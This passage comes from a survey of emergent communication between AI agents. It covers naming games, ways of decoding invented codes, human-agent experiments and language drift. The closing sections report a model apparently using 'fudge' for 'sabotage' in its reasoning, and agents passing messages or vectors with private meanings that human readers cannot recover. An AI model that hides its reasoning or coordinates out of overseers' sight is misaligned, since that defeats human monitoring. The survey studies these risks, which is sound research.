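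These names fit human categories much better than the CelebA symbols did, but most of the fit arises without communication. Agents that never communicated scored about 0.65. The pictures fell into ten visibly different kinds, and the researchers had supplied exactly ten names. Communication raised the score by about 0.1 and produced nearly all of the agreement on names.

Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) found the same result in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, using scans of ten fruits and vegetables that two cameras viewed from different angles. They trained each agent's vision network separately and then froze it, so that only the names and categories could change. Agents using the acceptance rule matched the human categories better, and agreed on names more often, than agents that accepted everything or did not communicate. All the scores come from views of the ten objects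 that the agents had trained on, so they don't show how the agents would name a new object.

*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game from two agents to any number. The 2026 study also simulated populations of up to 16 agents, which recovered the categories better than agents that did not communicate. But these agents all started from one agent's labels, so the simulations don't show whether a population of this size would agree on names from scratch. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) applies the same acceptance rule to emotion instead of objects.

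People can play this game too, because it does not require access to a partner's internal states. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, analysed games between 69 people and a computer agent. In each game, the person and the agent gave each of ten notched circles the name A, B or C. The circles belonged to three hidden categories. The person could see each circle's lightness, size and notch angle, while the agent received its lightness and colour, so neither could reliably work out the categories alone.

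When the computer followed the acceptance rule, the match between its names and the hidden categories rose from 0.06 to 0.61 over 200 naming exchanges. When it accepted every name, the match ended at 0.47, but the difference between 0.61 and 0.47 was not statistically significant. When it rejected every name, its names agreed clearly less with what the two partners' observations jointly implied. People roughly followed the rule without knowing it. According to a line fitted to their choices, they accepted about 20% of names when the rule gave an acceptance probability of 0, and about 85% when it gave 1. An earlier experiment, *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023), had found a similar pattern when people played with each other.

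These people and the computer did come to share a code, but only because the people helped to make it.

### A student that stops adapting

Neural agents are often trained together, and this may make their messages harder to read. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, studied this with agents that communicate through examples instead of symbols. A teacher network chooses examples to convey a concept, and a student network has to guess the concept from them. If both learn at the same time, any consistent code will work, as in Lewis's game. The teacher might use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog", and the student would learn to understand it.

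Milli and colleagues therefore trained the networks one at a time. They first trained the student on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose the most helpful examples for it. In one task, the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it. The student has learned from such points that the rectangle contains every point it receives, so the teacher's best choice is a pair of opposite corners. Human teachers also tend to choose these.

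In another task, the images varied in size, colour, shape and border. A sensible way to teach "red" is to show two images that have nothing else in common, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. Teachers trained in turn chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection and 0% for teachers trained jointly with their students. For groups of animals, a good pair comes from different branches of the group, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape". Teachers trained in turn always chose such pairs, while jointly trained teachers did so at most 20% of the time.

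Milli and colleagues also tested the examples on people. In one experiment, 80 people saw two examples of each concept and then decided which of four new images belonged to it. They were right 76% of the time with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones (guessing would give 50%). In a harder experiment with 60 people, each concept was a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two different values. People learned 18% of these concepts from the teacher's examples and 8% from random ones. Many seem to have assumed that the lengths clustered around a single value, and so that a line halfway between the two examples would belong. Neither experiment included examples from jointly trained teachers, so they do not measure how much it helped people to train the teacher and student in turn rather than jointly.

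For the teacher's examples to be interpretable, the student had to stay fixed. When Milli and colleagues trained a student on random examples but then let both networks change, the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start. Even with a fixed student, the teacher's training signal passed through the student's network, which language games rule out. Readability therefore evidently depended more on the student no longer adapting than on the two networks being separate.

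This method is hard to transfer to invented symbols. The student can learn from random examples that a picture of an orangutan is connected to "ape", because that connection exists before any agent communicates, but symbol 71 has no such connection. The meanings in these experiments also came from people, who had sorted the examples into concepts beforehand.

### A common code and a readable one

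The fourth prediction is that a common code depends on swapping roles in a population. It holds up well for fixed roles, where speakers in all four of Toquebiau and colleagues' settings kept largely separate codes, although nearly everyone understood them. Graesser and colleagues' results with pairs support the part about isolated agents. But swapping roles alone produced only partial agreement, with a conventionality of 54% on ManyNames, and raising it above 90% required imitation.

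Agents may not need to swap roles if they adopt each other's words in some other way. In the Metropolis–Hastings game, a listener that accepts a name keeps it as its own name for the object. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that the mathematics would work even if the same agent always spoke.

When Graesser and colleagues brought a community of ten agents into contact with a smaller community that had trained separately, both ended up using essentially the larger community's language. Agents that still used the smaller community's original language did little better than chance when communicating with speakers of the final language. A single person who joined a large population of agents would probably also have to do most of the adapting.

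A person would need five dictionaries to read the five speakers with fixed roles on CelebA, but only one to read the agents in the full model, where about 36 entries would cover 95% of what they say. However, the fact that ten agents agree on how to use symbol 93 doesn't make its dictionary entry any easier to write.

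## Reading an invented code after training

To write a dictionary entry for a symbol, researchers usually record many games and note what the symbol occurs with, as Toquebiau and colleagues did for the faces. This record shows how a message relates to what the speaker sees or does, but not whether it affected the listener. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour.

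In a reference game, a high success rate is good evidence of both, because the listener can't identify the target without the message. A high rate is weaker evidence in games where agents can also act on what they see for themselves.

### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on such a game. In each round, both agents see a new random payoff table, which gives each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. They exchange messages, and then each chooses an action.

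To measure signalling, Lowe and colleagues used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then takes action a. Suppose an agent takes two actions equally often, and always sends A before the first and B before the second. Its score is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its actions, the score is 0.

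| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered in place of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message weights never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The first row's score is not evidence of communication, because agents in the second row scored about the same even though they never received each other's real messages and so could not have learned anything from them. The scores were similar because each agent chose its actions and its messages with the same hidden layers, which learn to separate rounds by the action each round calls for. As a by-product, the messages also differ with the action, even if nobody trains the part of the network that produces them.

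Measuring whether an agent listens requires changing the message it receives. Lowe and colleagues held a round fixed, tried every possible message and calculated how the listener's choice would change. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, applies the formula above to one agent's message and the other agent's action. It was within 2% of the value for no influence in 89% of rounds with two actions and 99.9% of rounds with eight. The agents learned little from the messages that they couldn't already predict from the payoffs.

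The researcher has to hold the round fixed because an average over rounds can hide listening. For example, one agent might always announce its action truthfully and the other might always make the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change between rounds, so over many rounds each announcement is followed by each reply equally often. The average then shows no relation between messages and replies, although the listener uses every message.

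A person could still write a correct entry for these agents, such as "A: about to take the first action", and use it to predict what the speaker will do. That may be enough for someone monitoring a single agent, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the two agents coordinate, because the messages play almost no part in that.

Many tests of decodability measure only signalling. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier correctly identified an agent's situation from its invented symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, so the code was partly decodable, at least by a program.

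Agents can also communicate successfully while interpreting the signals differently, as with *va* in the Talking Heads experiments. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) adapted the language game for agents in separate rooms. The sender sees the state of the world and the receiver acts on the signal, but they share only the signal and the reward. Every population learned to coordinate perfectly. In some pairs, however, an agent would have responded to its own signal with a different action from its partner's. These pairs could not coordinate successfully with a newcomer. The problem did not arise with three or more agents that all played with each other, because each agent then hears signals from at least two partners and can't respond correctly to both if they use the same signal for different states.

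Kondylidis and colleagues meant the separate rooms as an extreme model of people and machines that perceive the world very differently. A person could work smoothly with an agent and still misread its messages in the same way.

### Matching messages to phrases by belief

A translator needs a way to decide whether an agent's message and a human phrase mean the same thing. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) propose that the two do if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. "Neuralese" here means the lists of numbers that agents exchange.

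Let x_a be what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. A listener who knows how often the speaker sends message z in each situation can use Bayes' rule to work out what the speaker is probably seeing:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x′ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is the average difference between the two beliefs, over the situations in which speakers would use them:

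q(z, z′) = E[ Σ_{x_a} β(z, x_b) log (β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b)) ]

This is 0 if the beliefs are always identical. The best translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the idea with two languages for shapes. One has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. Suppose there are three equally likely shapes: a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon. The first four columns show what a listener would believe.

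| Message | Triangle (large) | Hexagon (large) | Octagon (small) | Mismatch with "hexagon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "many" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The method translates "hexagon" as "many", which is vague but true. Suppose the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Few" would always make it pull the correct lever for the hexagon, but with "many" it would have to guess. A method designed only for success at the task would therefore choose "few", and the listener would pull the correct lever while believing that the shape was a triangle. Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

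They also proved a limit on how much reward an ideally rational listener can lose through this choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, translation lowers the average reward by at most √(2D). For a mismatch of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For a mismatch of 0.69, as in the example, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The method uses recordings of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people, so it needs no list of messages with their English equivalents. Both groups must play the same game, because the formula compares messages and phrases through the situations in which speakers use them. The method thus relies on a kind of common grounding instead of shared words. It chooses from phrases people have already used, so it can't create categories that people lack.

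Andreas and colleagues tested it on reference games with colours and birds, and on a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other must avoid a collision. They collected nearly 400 driving games between people. Most tests of understanding used a "model human", a program trained on human data to identify which situation a phrase describes. Its answers matched those of real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

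In both reference games, matching beliefs worked better than choosing the phrase people most often used in the same situations. In the colour game, the model human did slightly better with translated messages than with people's own descriptions. Driving was much harder. The listener had to decide which of two situations a message came from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Speaker and listener | Random translation | Most common phrase | Matching beliefs | Shared language |
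|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to model human | 50% | 45% | 57% | – |
| Person to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | – |
| Agent to agent | – | – | – | 85% |
| Person to model human | – | – | – | 77% |

The translations of driving messages were readable English, but they conveyed little of what the agents told each other. In another test, an agent drove with a replay of a real person's moves and translated messages. The completion rate was 67% with belief matching and 64% with random translations, so a fairly high completion rate was weak evidence that the agent had understood the person.

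### People as senders and receivers

Some researchers have put a person in an agent's place. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), four predators hunt on a small grid. Capturing prey takes two predators, but they can't see each other. A person chose one predator's messages from the 16 available, while trained networks chose the others'.

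The person chose messages with the help of a map. To make it, Li and colleagues recorded what the agents observed and which message they sent each time, then plotted the observations so that similar ones lay close together. Observations in the same cluster tended to go with the same message. During the game, the program marked the current observation on the map, and the person picked the message that seemed most likely at that point. Over 20 episodes, the team did better than with random messages and somewhat worse than when the agent chose its own. This shows that the code could be decoded with the right records, but the person never had to read a message and could pick one from the map without knowing what it meant.

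Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, tried to make the symbols easier to learn. Most neural agents use symbols that are equally different from one another, so knowing what one means doesn't help a person guess another. The agents in this study learned a position for each symbol in a continuous space, and symbols with similar meanings ended up close together. A person who understands two neighbouring symbols can guess what one between them means. In a reference game, people interpreted these symbols without labels, and did so better than with the usual kind.

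Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, tested how people learn such a code through use. In the game, a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who can send a symbol to show where it is. The trained agents used nine symbols, each for a different patch of the grid, and neighbouring patches tended to have neighbouring symbols. The analysis covered 76 people, who each played 20 games as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent as their partner. Nobody told them what the symbols meant. Half used the spatially arranged symbols, and the other half used ordinary symbols that appeared in random places on the same display.

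Teams with the arranged symbols took 12.74 steps on average to find the child, compared with 13.64 for the others. Nearly all of this advantage came from games in which the person was the child and sent the message (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to read the message, results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of symbol. People chose faster with practice, but Karten and colleagues did not directly observe an improvement in team performance. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn to send messages in an invented code than that they can learn to read them. It also had no group without messages, so it doesn't show how much the symbols helped.

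In a second experiment, 126 people drove a car through a junction among cars controlled by agents. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the screen, which showed where other cars were likely to be, so people didn't need to learn the code. They crossed safely in 74.6% of games when the agents sent messages all the time, and in about 80% when the agents sent them half the time or less. This suggests that too many messages can burden people even when the code is translated.

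*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested people who had no training in the code. Fifteen people read messages from models that already handled both images and English, and matched each message to one of ten pictures of flags. They were right 85% of the time with ordinary five-word descriptions and 43% of the time with one-word messages that a model had devised for efficiency. Guessing would give 10%, so people understood some of the one-word messages without training. However, the messages differed in length as well as style, and the model's knowledge of English helped readers in a way that a code invented from nothing would not.

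### Automatic decoders

Newer tools aim to spare researchers the work of going through messages by hand. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, describe a program that looks for fixed patterns in four steps:

1. It groups the pictures by one attribute, such as the first shape, and collects the messages for each group.
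2. It finds positions in the message where the symbol is the same throughout a group.
3. If several positions change together from group to group, it treats them as one pattern.
4. It discards positions that are the same in every message, since they can't distinguish anything.

One set of pictures showed two simple shapes, such as a square above a circle. In one code, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. If the other three all held symbol 10, both shapes were solid, but a reader couldn't tell which shapes they were. No pattern revealed how the shapes were arranged. These gaps would show a reader that the agents didn't describe the whole picture.

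The program was less useful with photographs of people, animals and round objects. It found between 12 and 25 rules for each speaker, but in one of these codes every rule tied a long combination of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding", so knowing one rule didn't help with reading another. The program gave its clearest results for the agents describing shapes, even though they succeeded in only 24% to 36% of games, while the agents describing photographs picked the right one about 95% of the time.

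The rules translate a code into human terms, but only into attributes that the researchers have listed. They record what a symbol occurs with, so researchers would still need a test like that of Lowe and colleagues to show that the listener uses the symbol. Vanderplaetse and colleagues did not test whether the rules help people.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' messages into full English sentences. The agents described photographs in messages of six symbols. The translator learned from a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, without being told which messages and captions belonged to the same picture. It starts as a language model trained on English and then adapts to the agents' code by translating sentences into the other language and learning to recover the originals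 from the results. Unlike the method of Andreas and colleagues, it doesn't use the situation in which each message was sent. It relies on the two collections having similar patterns, which is plausible because both describe the same kind of photographs.

Levy and colleagues compared the translations with human captions using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. The best result was 9.21, for agents that had to distinguish pictures from different categories. The same system scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions, and 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. CLIP score, which compares a text with the picture itself, was 0.19 for the best translations, 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for the untrained agents. On this measure, the best translations were a little over a quarter of the way from the untrained agents' score to the score for real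 captions.

The translations often captured the main theme of a picture but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. These errors are hard to notice because the output is readable English, and a reader who had only the translation could not tell which details came from the agents. The untrained agents are a weak comparison, because a fluent caption for the wrong picture might share many words with the right one. Captions shuffled among the pictures would have been a stricter test. The scores suggest that the codes are partly decodable, but all the scoring was automatic, so the study doesn't show what people would learn from the translations. Translation quality on the same pictures did not correlate between training runs, which Levy and colleagues take as a sign that each run produces its own code.

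Language models may take over some of this work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes giving a model examples of agents' behaviour and the state of their surroundings, then asking it to describe the code in ordinary words. *GlossoGen* (2026) uses a model to label messages between agents that are themselves language models. The labelling model receives a grammar already worked out for the code and marks, for example, where one agent asks another what a symbol means. The answers to such questions could also help a human reader, since they may explain the code in plain language.

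*Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) aims to make the code itself readable. The speaker and listener are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and each learns on its own from a reward they share. Bhardwaj calls the resulting symbols "human-understandable". The best evidence for this is a code for six shapes in two colours.

| | T | Square | Diagonal cross | Upright cross | Vertical line | Horizontal line |
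|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | eee, ee | d | e | be | b | bbb, bb |
| Blue | aaa, aa | f | a | ca | c | ccc, cc |

Someone who knows the red words can work out the blue ones by replacing *e* with *a*, *d* with *f* and *b* with *c*, which makes the code unusually easy to decode. The code is less regular for shapes, since doubling a letter turns a vertical line into a horizontal one but a diagonal cross into a T. Inspecting the listener's network also revealed a hint of structure, as the representations of the three "red" letters lay close together, and so did those of the three "blue" ones. The speaker's network showed no such grouping.

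Nobody could tell on sight that *ee* means a red T. Bhardwaj alone interpreted the codes and reports no test with other readers. The results were less clear-cut in other tasks. In one, a speaker had to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a grid of nine squares. The speaker had 27 possible messages, enough to give each square its own, but it learned to indicate only two areas, using CCC for one and AAA for the other. The rescuer found the survivor 65% of the time, compared with 34% for a baseline. A person could learn this code quickly but would still have to search the indicated area for the survivor.

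## Bringing human words into the game

Decoding is hard partly because it starts after the agents have settled on their symbols. Researchers can avoid much of it by giving agents human words before or during training. A person can then understand the messages without decoding them, as long as the agents keep using the words as people do.

### Agents with a tutor

*Language Games for Autonomous Robots* (Steels, 2001) describes a guessing game between a person and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The person says "look", holds up a ball and says "ball". The robot finds an object in its camera image, compares it with stored views of objects, and repeats the word as a question. If the person says yes, the robot links the word to what it saw or, if it already knew the word, raises the word's score. The game narrows down what a new word can mean, since someone who holds up a strange object and says "Look,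 wrob" is almost certainly naming that object. Steels gives no accuracy figures for AIBO and calls such dialogues extraordinarily difficult to build, partly because the person and the robot may attend to different things.

AIBO learned directly from someone who already used "ball" for balls. In the Talking Heads experiment, people taught words to agents, but the agents then passed those words to each other with nobody to correct them. Steels describes the resulting language as only partly influenced by human language.

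Nevens and colleagues measured how well a tutor can teach, with a program rather than a person as the tutor. The tutor knew 19 English words for the simple 3D objects in CLEVR: three shapes, eight colours, two sizes, two materials and four positions. It had a written description of each object, while the learner had only measurements. In each game, the tutor chose an object and sent a word that applied to nothing else in the scene. The rest was an ordinary guessing game, except that the tutor did not learn from it.

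| Learner's measurements | Success with one word | Success with up to four words |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the written descriptions | 100% | 97% |
| Extracted from the image | 91% | 83% |

With one word, the learner reached these levels after about 500 games. The ten agents that invented their own words for CLEVR images needed about 50,000 games between them, or 10,000 each, to reach 90%. The learner's games were easier in one respect, because the tutor skipped any object that no single word could pick out.

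The tutor also affected which channels the learner relied on. The agent-invented word *demoxu* referred mostly to small spheres, but its entry contained only measures of size. The learner's entry for "sphere" used an object's width-to-height ratio, how closely its outline follows a circle, and how much of its bounding box it fills. In another test, the learner saw cubes in only four of the eight colours. Its entries for those colours gave very little weight to shape, and it did almost as well when the colours of cubes and cylinders were swapped.

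A human word can mean something different to a learner than it does to people. The learner recognised metal objects largely by the brightness of their colour, which works in CLEVR because metal there is shinier than rubber. A person understands "metal" as a material, so the person and the learner would probably disagree about a brightly lit piece of rubber.

Some categories are also much harder to teach than others. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught simple programs nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as *slithy* and *vorpal*. The programs compared photographs using features from DINOv2, the image encoder that several of the neural agents used. After receiving five examples of each of three words, they had to name new photographs. The table gives results for a program that stored the average of its examples.

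| What each word covered | Correct names |
|---|---|
| One category, such as frogs | 94% |
| Two similar categories | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
| Two very different categories | 53% |

Guessing would give 33%, and programs that stored every example separately did no better. Vera then tested whether similarity of appearance or of meaning mattered, using pairs of categories that were similar in one way but not the other. The program was right 88% of the time when the two categories looked alike to the encoder but had unrelated meanings, and 82% when they had related meanings but looked different. A tutor may therefore struggle to teach an agent a category whose members people group by meaning but which look different to the agent, at least with so few examples.

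Exchanging names had little effect on how often these learners agreed. Several of them, each taught from different examples, all agreed on 93% of photographs without exchanging names and on 98% when they did. They already agreed on most photographs because they all used the same encoder.

### Naming pictures between games

A tutor has to take part in every game. Lazaridou and colleagues found a less demanding method for their photograph game, in which unsupervised symbols had matched human categories only loosely. The speaker spent half its time playing the game as before and the other half practising giving photographs their usual names from a list of 100. It used the same internal representation of the pictures for both tasks, so the researchers hoped it would use the names in the game too.

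It often did. The agents still won all their games, and purity rose to 70%, from 41% for the same speaker without naming practice. The advantage over chance also grew, from 23 to 37 percentage points. When the target was something on the list, the speaker sent exactly the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

A second experiment tested how people interpreted the words when the pictures mostly showed things outside the speaker's vocabulary of 100 names. The agents now played with regions cut from ordinary photographs, while the speaker kept practising the same names. Lazaridou and colleagues took 298 pairs of pictures from games the agents had won, replaced each symbol with its English word, and asked people which picture was more related to the word. Only 8% of the pairs showed something that people had described with one of the 100 words.

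People chose the right picture 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They would get that score if they knew the answer for about 36% of the pairs and guessed the rest. The speaker often succeeded by sending a word associated with the picture. When it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly, and eight out of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land. These messages work only for someone who can see both pictures, since a person given only the word "dolphin" would expect a picture of a dolphin.

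Agents can use descriptions instead of single names. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to describe their observations in language that people had defined. According to the paper, these agents worked better with new partners and with people than agents that had invented a code did.

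### Language drift

When agents that start with human words train for task success, the words may drift from their ordinary human meanings. This is called language drift. Reward alone doesn't prevent it because, as in Lewis's game, agents can earn just as much reward with a code that departs from English.

Researchers noticed the problem early. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), agents discussed which object in a picture was the target, and they became more successful as their language drifted. Changing the reward made their dialogue easier to interpret, but drift remained the method's main problem.

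Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that let them measure drift exactly. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates the English into German. Both have learned to translate before the game begins. The speaker's reward rises with the probability the listener assigns to the correct German sentence. The English is not scored during the game, but the researchers can compare it with a correct English version.

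Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the reward to hold the English in place:

R = log p_B(German | message) + β₁ log p_LM(message) + β₂ log p_G(picture | message)

The first term is the original reward. The second measures how likely the message is as English, according to a language model trained on English text. The third uses a network that matches captions to pictures, and rewards messages that fit the picture the French sentence describes. β₁ and β₂ set the weights of the two added terms. The table gives BLEU scores for both translations. The ranges cover language models trained on four collections of text.

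| Speaker's reward | Match with correct English | Match with correct German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Task only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and language model | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| All three | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. In one message, the speaker repeated "table" six times. In another run, it used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where "child" was the right word, although "punk" was never paired with children in the training data. The listener learned the new meaning and correctly wrote *kind*, the German for "child".

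Despite the study's title, the language model did most to prevent drift. It restored 9 to 13 points of the English score, and the pictures added another 1.1 to 2.0. On their own, the pictures hardly helped, but BLEU rewards ordinary phrasing, so it may understate the pictures' contribution. A fluent sentence can score well under a language model even when its meaning is wrong. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker that says "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They found some cases like "punk" when they used the language model alone, but none when they added the pictures.

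The German was better with all three terms than with the task reward alone, perhaps because ordinary English gave the two agents a steadier code. Freezing the speaker, so that only the listener learned, prevented drift altogether but limited the German score to 22.37.

### True sentences with private meanings

BLEU compares words and doesn't show whether a person would understand the message. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) therefore put people in the listener's place. Their speakers described cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, to a listener that had to choose between two similar scenes. The listener learned alongside the speaker.

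| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then game | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then game, with a penalty for departing from the captioning model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and game together | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, then choosing between ready-made sentences | 83% | 86% |

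People could not understand anything from the speaker whose partner was most successful in the game. Even after learning from captions, every speaker whose wording the game could change did worse with people than a speaker that had never played.

The last speaker avoided this because its captioning model, which proposed 20 sentences about the target, stayed fixed. During the game, the speaker learned only which of them to send, partly by estimating how a listener would interpret each one. It could learn to mention what distinguished the target without changing what any word meant. For comparison, when people chose the most distinctive human caption for each scene, other people understood them 97% of the time.

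Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift affects grammar, as in "it is camping camping", and they measure it by the probability a language model gives the message. Semantic drift affects what words refer to, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground, and they measure it with a model that also takes the picture as input. Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the agent's partner interprets a message and how a person does, and they estimate it by comparing the partner's success with people's.

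Pragmatic drift can occur even when every word keeps its meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by letting a speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target. When the speaker learned only which caption to choose, its partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When both agents' vision networks could change too, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the partner chose correctly. The two agents must have attached some further meaning to the sentence, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. The methods for finding meanings in grammar or vocabulary would not reveal it, because the sentence is good English and true.

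A partner that doesn't adapt makes such private agreements harder, as in Milli and colleagues' experiments with a frozen student. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. Success with people rose by 1 to 6 points for three of the speakers and fell by 3 points for the fourth.

### Agents built on language models

Language models have largely replaced the small captioning networks in this work. They are trained on English before they play any game, so researchers can ask whether they develop useful shortcuts as people do, and whether people could understand those shortcuts.

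When two people refer to the same thing repeatedly, they usually settle on a short expression for it. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tested whether language models do the same in a game with four everyday items, such as a dustpan. The speaker had to describe one item at a time without naming it, and each item came up six times. Without special training, none of the models formed such conventions, and many sent longer messages as the game went on. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

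Hua and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, on examples from television scripts in which characters first mention something at length and later refer to it more briefly. The training favoured the full version for the first mention and the short version for later ones. After this training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over the game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's shrank by 14%. People's messages ended at 17.3 characters. The human figure excludes about a third of the participants, who had apparently misread the instructions and kept changing their descriptions.

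The shortened messages are probably still readable. The models most often dropped part of an earlier description, as people do. The listener was a separate language model that did not train with them, so it could not learn a private meaning for "Mike has a hat" through weight updates.

Knowing English does not lead a model to use it when the symbols are new. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) studied a game in which a speaker sees examples of a rule for changing coloured grids, such as "rotate, then recolour". The speaker sends eight invented symbols to a listener that never saw the examples, and the listener applies the rule to a new grid. Most of the experiments used small networks. In the best conditions with reward alone, the listener got the whole grid right for 15.8% of new three-step rules. An untrained listener that learned the finished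 code got 11% to 12% right, so other agents could learn it. A person might find it harder, because the categories in a related experiment bore little relation to how people describe the same rules in English.

Reward alone also often failed in a way that leaves nothing to read. The speaker sent nearly the same message for every rule, the listener learned to ignore it, and the speaker then had no reason to vary it. Capone prevented this with an extra term in the speaker's training:

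H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the speaker's probability distribution over symbols in one game, and H measures how spread out a distribution is. The difference is zero if the speaker behaves the same way in every game, and grows as its messages depend more on what it sees. In a small pilot, two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B played with 32 symbols that had no English meaning. Their code collapsed in all eight runs without the extra term, but with it, seven of eight saved versions had an informative code and solved 6% to 8% of new rules.

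Other set-ups leave the language model unchanged, which may make the code easier to inspect. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), only the agents' written instructions and their record of recent games change, and a person can read both. The agents in *From Signals to Structure* explain each message in up to 20 words of English, but an explanation may not match how the agent uses the message. In one sample, an agent sends A B A for a small blue circle but explains that A B A stands for a small red circle and that it identified the target by elimination.

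### Whether messages between models stay readable

Direct tests with people are rare. In one, the flag game in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, the models often understood the messages they had devised better than people did.

Drift can also affect what a model writes for itself. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites evidence that o3, an OpenAI model, consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning, much as the translating agents used "punk" for "child". It proposes testing agents on the same events, certifying the terms they apply in the same way, and restricting them to those terms. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. However, the test compares agents only with each other, so "fudge" would pass if every agent used it to mean "sabotage". Including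 people in the test would be an obvious way to close this gap.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that a message between language models could remain grammatical while its real function depends on internal states that a human reader can't recover. This is the same worry as pragmatic drift. The warning is an argument about what joint training could produce, and its best experimental support still comes from the cartoon scenes.

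In some systems, agents no longer use words to communicate with each other. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they pass on a model's internal records of the text it has processed, which carry far more information than words but which a third party cannot read. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude per step. It describes a common compromise in which agents exchange vectors while they work, which people cannot read, and use ordinary language for final answers and explanations.

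### Which of these agents are grounded

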